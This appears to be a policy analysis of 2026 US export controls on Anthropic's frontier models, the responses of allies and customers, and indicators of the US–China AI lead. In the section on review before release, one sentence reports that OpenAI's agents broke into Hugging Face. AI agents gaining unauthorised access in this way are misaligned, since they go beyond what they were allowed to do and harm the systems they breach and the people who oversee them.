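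The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, an American company that shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in California has legally exported it to Canada. But the rule applies only when the company releases the technology itself, and it is far from clear that a company does so when its model answers a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

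| What the government might control | How well the law fits | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to build or use another controlled item | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Poorly, because the bureau has long treated remote use of software as a service | Every foreign user |

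Lutnick's letter is hardest to defend because it restricted the models as a whole. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives evidently saw this as a gap in the law, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use.

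The government could reply that distillation makes using a model much like receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With a lot of effort, programmers can also reconstruct something like the source code of a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

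The legal doubts did little to slow the order's effect. Companies facing criminal penalties usually comply first and argue afterwards, and Anthropic shut down its models within hours even though it disagreed with the government. A legally doubtful power can therefore be very effective for a few weeks, but it is much less useful for a restriction meant to last for years, because a court has time to strike it down. The November rule on rented chips has a firmer legal basis because it controls the supply of physical goods.

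### Sorting countries or sorting models

The Biden administration had tried a broader and more orderly approach with its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which covered the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced models' weights worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained cut off from American chips. Most countries fell in between and could buy chips in ordinary quantities, but faced extra checks on large computing clusters and a ban on the very largest.

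Countries in the middle group resented their placement. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members close to Russia, would feel slighted "bitterly". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

| | AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Order of 12 June 2026 | Letter of 26 June 2026 |
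|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Advanced chips and model weights | Any use of two named models | Mythos 5 only |
| Who was restricted | Depended on the country | Every foreign national | Foreign nationals outside the approved organisations and Anthropic |
| How companies learned of it | Published rule for the whole industry | Private letter to one company | Private letter to one company |
| How it ended | Rescinded in May 2025 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Superseded after four days |

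The Diffusion rule was meant to control where the hardware and the weights were, while the June order controlled who could use the finished product. Under the rule, a French company would still have been able to send questions to a model in an American data centre. Each country could at least read the rule and see how it would be treated. A Polish official could work out how many chips Poland could buy and lobby for better treatment. In June, nobody outside Anthropic and the government saw the terms until journalists obtained the letter, and Britain and Canada, like China, had no access.

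Unlike the earlier measures, the approved list of 26 June set access by organisation, and for a single especially dangerous model. This was a step towards the graded access that Chicago Policy Review predicts, which it calls "capability tiering". An approved list is easier to enforce than the first order was, because a developer can verify a few hundred organisations much more reliably than the nationality of millions of users.

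### How allies and customers responded

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access along with everyone else. Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get access back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission objected that the order discriminated against Europeans (Bertuzzi, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed reliance on too few models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option".

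The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access to their models, according to the Associated Press account in Newsday (2026). He proposed cooperating with Washington while preparing for that cooperation to fail. Governments would deploy the most advanced models through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported, and France would invest more in its own AI industry.

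French and Dutch politicians from rival parties, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, called for AI sovereignty (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). But Euronews (2026) found European governments far from united on how much to spend to reduce their dependence. The Commission had announced its technological sovereignty plan before the order, so not all the activity that summer was a response to the order.

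Japan's Sakana AI used the opportunity to advertise its competing Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Lawfare predicts that the lost trust will be hard to rebuild, and Prospect predicts that customers who give up on the United States will mostly turn to Chinese open models.

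Other businesses had to work out what the order meant for their own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of a model's users. A bank with offices in New York and London might have to give its two teams different models, or give both teams the weaker one.

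So far there is more evidence of anger than of lost business. Use of Fable 5 on Vercel's service soon recovered, although new customers accounted for most of the recovery.

### Review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Critics said the export controls amounted to a licensing system.

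In practice, developers also had less freedom to opt out of the voluntary system. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was almost certainly OpenAI. According to Axios, OpenAI had called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable. It had received no such letter, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that did. The executive order gave federal agencies until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities.

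Anthropic complained that the June order had no published standard and no fair procedure, but it does not object to government control as such. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published standards would favour large developers that can afford the testing, but foreign customers would know in advance what might cause a shutdown.

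The government has gentler tools than switching a model off. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) calls for more choices between those two extremes. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds so that every developer knew which abilities would require a licence. In July, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend a developer's main product with little notice.

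### Selling American AI while restricting it

The Commerce Department, which issued the order, also runs the American AI Exports Program. The department is asking foreign governments to build on American technology while claiming the power to withdraw part of it overnight. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration needs a more coherent and transparent policy before other countries will trust American AI.

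Promoting AI exports and restricting access do not have to conflict. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, wants the United States to export its computing technology widely, but not to China. That requires controls that exclude China without cutting off other countries. The June order cut off everybody, which undermines an export programme by giving buyers reason to doubt that their access will last.

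Buyers can also choose which parts of the American package to take. If a cautious ministry bought only the chips and ran an open-weight model on them, American companies would still make a sale, but Washington would lose much of its day-to-day control.

Beijing has less control over the models Chinese companies have already released, because most of the leading ones are open-weight. It reportedly may restrict exports of the most advanced models, but it could withhold only the next generation. Beijing would gain leverage if Chinese developers moved to closed models, but their models would then be less attractive to customers who fear being cut off.

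### When control of access is usable

The June order won concessions from an American company, Anthropic, which changed its safeguards and offered the government more access. Lutnick then lifted the controls. Washington had not asked France or Canada for anything, so they could do nothing to end the shutdown except complain. The order therefore shows that the government can cut access quickly, but not whether threatening to do so would change another state's policy.

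Such a threat would depend first on whether the customer had a substitute. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. The abilities in the Amazon report were available elsewhere, but Mythos 5's full abilities had no equal substitute in June, so a defender who lost them had a real reason to bargain.

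Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. A closed model is easy to switch off, but it is hard to know who is using it. A ban based on nationality would therefore stop allies more reliably than adversaries, because a spy can open an account under a false name, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will give its real one. Switching the model off for everyone would stop the spy, but it would also cut off Americans, and no government could keep that up for long.

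Customers are likely to respond to repeated threats of a shutdown by preparing a backup before they give up American models. Suppose a foreign company gains $1 million a year by using the best American model instead of an open-weight one, and a sudden shutdown would cost it $5 million. If it could only stay or switch, it would switch when it thought the chance of a shutdown was above 20% a year. But it can also keep the American model and pay $200,000 a year to have an open-weight model ready, which reduces the cost of a shutdown to $1 million. The backup is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 5%. With a backup, the company would leave the American model only if that chance were above 80%.

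On these illustrative figures, one or two shutdowns would lead many customers to prepare for another but few to leave, and the next threat would then do a fifth as much damage. A cut-off is most effective the first time, when customers don't expect it. The United States used its first in June, over a dispute with one of its own companies.

Washington could probably get more from its allies by offering access than by threatening to remove it. Macron's proposal for trusted partners, made within a week of the shutdown, was in effect a request to join an approved list. In return for a place on such a list, an ally might agree to protect the model from theft, share what it learns about attacks or keep Chinese companies out of its data centres. It would have less reason to agree if Lutnick could still remove it from the list "at any time".

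## Signs that would show the advantage shifting

A government deciding how far to depend on American models, or how hard to bargain for access, has to judge whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. Many figures are available, but most arrive late, are easy to inflate, or would look much the same whichever country was gaining.

### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator changes before the outcome people care about. By the time AI had clearly raised a country's national income, for example, the advantage behind the rise would be years old, while chip orders change much sooner.

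A good indicator is also hard to fake. China's World AI Cooperation Organization grew from 29 signatories in July 2026 to 38 by early September, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026). Joining takes far less effort than rebuilding a public service on Chinese models, so the growth is better evidence of diplomatic success than of dependence.

Finally, the reading should be much more likely if one view is right than if its rival is. Bayes' rule shows how much a reading should change an observer's mind:

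new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the lead is growing ÷ chance if it is steady)

Suppose an observer thinks the American lead is equally likely to be growing or steady, and a new American model takes first place on a public index. If that were 95% likely with a growing lead and 90% likely with a steady one, the observer should raise the probability of a growing lead from 50% to 51%. Suppose instead that China takes more than a year to match an American model on private tests. If that were 60% likely with a growing lead and 10% likely with a steady one, the probability should rise from 50% to 86%.

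New benchmark records by American developers would also do little to settle the disagreement between Anthropic and Ding, since both would expect them. But if American models moved 18 months ahead and productivity still grew no faster at American firms than at Chinese ones, Ding's view would look much better than Anthropic's.

### What the existing frameworks track

JPMorganChase tracks seven areas: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and military and security uses. In its scorecard, it judges which country is ahead in each area and which way the advantage is moving. It also lists developments to watch, such as Chinese factories making advanced chips in volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. But it sets no thresholds, so two readers could disagree about whether the same event had shifted the advantage.

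The framework is most useful for slow changes that rarely make the news, such as growth in electricity supply. China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice the American total, and may add nearly six times as much generating capacity as the United States by 2030. But electricity alone is a misleading sign. JPMorganChase cites estimates that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, largely because they lack advanced servers. American data centres have only 1.7 times the power capacity of Chinese ones, while the American advantage in chips is far larger. Spare power would help China a great deal if it solved its chip shortage, but it adds little until then.

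In *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes a national scorecard covering public trust, innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. The commission criticises existing measurement for mixing up leading indicators, which give early warning, with lagging ones, which confirm what has already happened. Its examples of leading indicators include a shortage of trained teachers and longer waits to connect data centres to the power grid. Productivity gains and public backlash are lagging indicators.

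Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the outcome it is compared with. A model's test score comes after the purchase of the chips that trained it but well before any effect on the economy. The proposed scorecard mostly tracks American progress, so every measure on it could improve while China improved faster.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional commission, pays more attention to industrial data. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper, describes how Chinese factories that use AI generate data for improving it. Because open models need less compute to deploy, this can continue even if export controls limit Chinese training runs. According to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the commission reported in August that American developers had largely used up the open internet, while China was collecting business and factory data that web crawlers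 could not reach. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control the AI supply chain "from wafer to weights".

This advantage is hard to measure. Chinese companies list datasets for sale on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, but the number of listings would not show whether the data is good. A better sign would be Chinese robots beating American ones at unfamiliar tasks in independent tests. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly criticizes looking only at chips, cloud services and models, because China is competing on deployment.

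### Ten indicators

The thresholds in this table are rough judgements, and the readings are the latest available in early December 2026.

| What it measures | Latest reading | Change that would signal a shift | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time China needs to match an American model on private tests | CAISI: 8 months overall, May 2026. AISI: 4–7 months in hacking for open models, July, broadly unchanged in December | Under 3 months, or over 12, for two American flagships in a row | It leaves out unreleased models and depends on the choice of tests |
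| Usable compute | Epoch AI: Nvidia's 2026 output about 26 times Huawei's | The ratio falls below 10 | It omits rented, smuggled and stockpiled chips |
| Chinese output of advanced chips and memory | Epoch AI: 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, only 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Most Huawei chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Factories announce capacity long before they make working chips |
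| Time between major Chinese releases | About 6 months at Moonshot; Z.ai's GLM-5.5 late, November 2026 | Several developers take a year or more | A developer can release a weak model on time or hold back a strong one |
| AI's share of AI research | Anthropic: 26%, August 2026 | The share passes half and models improve faster on private tests | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and leading work is not the same as speeding it up |
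| Adoption in industry | Census Bureau: a quarter of American businesses, reported December 2026 | Output per worker grows faster for several years in the industries that use AI most | It counts users, not gains |
| Adoption by armed forces | About 7 months for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic's models, as expected in September 2026 | One side regularly fields new models many months sooner than the other | Replacing software in offices is easier than changing how troops fight |
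| Foreign customers' choice of supplier | CLSA: Chinese models had 30% of OpenRouter spending, September 2026 | The share passes half, or governments move large contracts | It misses direct contracts and models on private machines |
| Movement of researchers | CFR: 37% of top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, July 2026 | Leading researchers move from American to Chinese developers in large numbers | Visa rules and exit bans affect who can move |
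| Openness of the best Chinese models | 商傳媒: a draft Chinese rule of 16 October 2026 would restrict or ban exports of 23 AI technologies | Developers keep the weights of their flagships private for a year or more | They may simply want more revenue |

Several of these measures can change for the same reason. If China lost access to rented chips, its releases could be delayed and it could take longer to catch up. An observer who counted all three as separate evidence would become too confident.

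Chinese chip output would be a more useful sign if it were tracked alongside the models trained on those chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that more Chinese developers were trying to move the early phases of training, which need the most computing power, onto Chinese chips. By December, China Telecom had trained a model with 285 billion parameters entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips, and Meituan had trained one on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). These are advances, but a standard frontier cluster has 100,000 chips, most of them faster. A Chinese model that matched the American frontier on private tests, and was developed without any American chips, would be the sign that the advantage was shifting.

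Customers' choices are harder to follow than the spending figures suggest. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. A survey asking companies which models their products depend on, and how long replacing them would take, would measure dependence better than any platform's figures.

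JPMorganChase thinks a Chinese move away from open models might reflect growing confidence, but it also mentions the need for revenue and concerns about safety. If confidence were the reason, the closed models should do better on private tests than the open ones they replaced, whereas a need for revenue might only lead to higher prices.

### Where researchers work

Export controls cannot fully contain what researchers know, and researchers' choices today affect the models built several years later. CFR projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past ten years continues. The ratio is now about 1.2 to one, so it would have to rise by more than 70% in about two years, which seems very fast for a change in where people work.

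Totals also don't show why the number of researchers changed. China could gain researchers because its universities train more of them, fewer leave, or some return from the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall in moves to the United States. This is better evidence than China's total that the United States has lost appeal, but tighter visa rules could produce the same fall.

Beijing also restricts movement. The founders of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and Meta later bought the company. JPMorganChase reports that Beijing then barred the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale. If other founders stay in China for fear of the same treatment, the figures will make China look more attractive than it is.

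The most informative job moves would be by people who have recently led the training of a frontier model, because a few of them could save a rival months of failed experiments. Patents are a weaker guide, because a company can file many without having an important idea. China received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents in 2024–2025.

### What Kimi K3 showed in July 2026

Kimi K3 is a good test of how to use these indicators. Within a week of its release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

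On 16 July there was good reason to think China had nearly caught up in building web pages and in some work by AI agents, but much less reason to think it had caught up in general. Moonshot had chosen which benchmarks to publish, and K3's early score on Epoch's index still put it months behind.

Suppose an observer thought before K3's release that there was a 10% chance China was about to draw level overall. If K3's public results were twice as likely if China had drawn level than if it was still months behind, they would have raised that probability to about 18%. That is a large increase, but it is far from a firm conclusion.

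A week later, the British and American government tests showed that K3 was far behind at hacking. If such a poor result was seven times as likely from a country still months behind as from one at parity, the probability of overall parity would have dropped to about 3%, lower than before K3 appeared. At the end of July, therefore, China was probably close in some commercially valuable skills, four or five months behind overall, and further behind in hacking. American developers might also have had better models that they had not released.

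Later evidence supports most of this. K3 soon slipped down the Artificial Analysis index, and by December the American lead there had widened. But K3's weakness in hacking did not last. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in later hacking tests. A low score can mean either that a developer is unable to build a capability or that it has not yet worked on it.

There is now more reason to think compute is holding Chinese developers back. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on 6 December Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on it. Founders have a reason to blame a shortage rather than their own staff, but the state-run *Global Times*, which published the article, has little interest in advertising Chinese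 weakness. Yan also said M4 was 55 times as efficient as the company's system of two months earlier, so the shortage may be pushing MiniMax to use its chips much better.

A better test begins on 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing data centres under the November rule on rented chips. If Chinese releases then slow and the lag on private tests grows beyond a year, rented compute was probably essential. If the lag stays between four and eight months, better algorithms, distillation and Chinese chips are making up for the lost compute, or the US government is granting most of the licences.

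### Signs of a hidden lead

The most important shift might not appear in public tests, because a developer whose model greatly speeds up its own research could gain more by keeping that model than by selling it. JPMorganChase calls DeepSeek's R1 a "forcing event" that exposed progress outsiders had missed. Some people in China have called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek".

Outsiders can estimate part of what they are missing from how long developers hold models back:

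lead including unreleased models = public lead + American delay − Chinese delay

With a public lead of eight months, the real lead is ten months if American developers hold models back for three months (roughly Anthropic's delay with Mythos Preview) and Chinese developers for one. If the American delay grew to nine months, the real lead would be 16 months with no change in the public lead. These delays usually become known only after a release, so estimates of the real lead are always somewhat out of date.

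Unexplained use of compute would be an earlier sign. Analysts can estimate a developer's total compute from chip purchases, leases, power permits and satellite images of data centres, then subtract what it needs to serve its customers. If the share left for research and training rose from half, as at OpenAI in 2025, to four-fifths and no better model appeared for a year, the developer might be using a better model privately, or a training run might have failed. In China, so many data centres may be idle that analysts would have to look at how much power a building draws rather than its size.

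A halt in publishing can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The equivalent today would be a group of well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and speaking at conferences but stayed with the same employer. This would be easier to notice at a university than at a leading American developer, which already keeps many of its methods secret.

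A sudden wave of software repairs with no announced model behind it could also point to a hidden model. The jump in Firefox repairs in April 2026, by contrast, had a known cause, Mythos Preview. Such waves are harder to interpret now that many software makers have capable models. One check would be to run the best public models on the old version of the code. If those models could not find the flaws that the developers had just fixed, somebody might have a better model.

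A government that used a hidden model to collect software flaws for attacks would try to avoid causing an unusual wave of repairs, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that no government has a secret lead.
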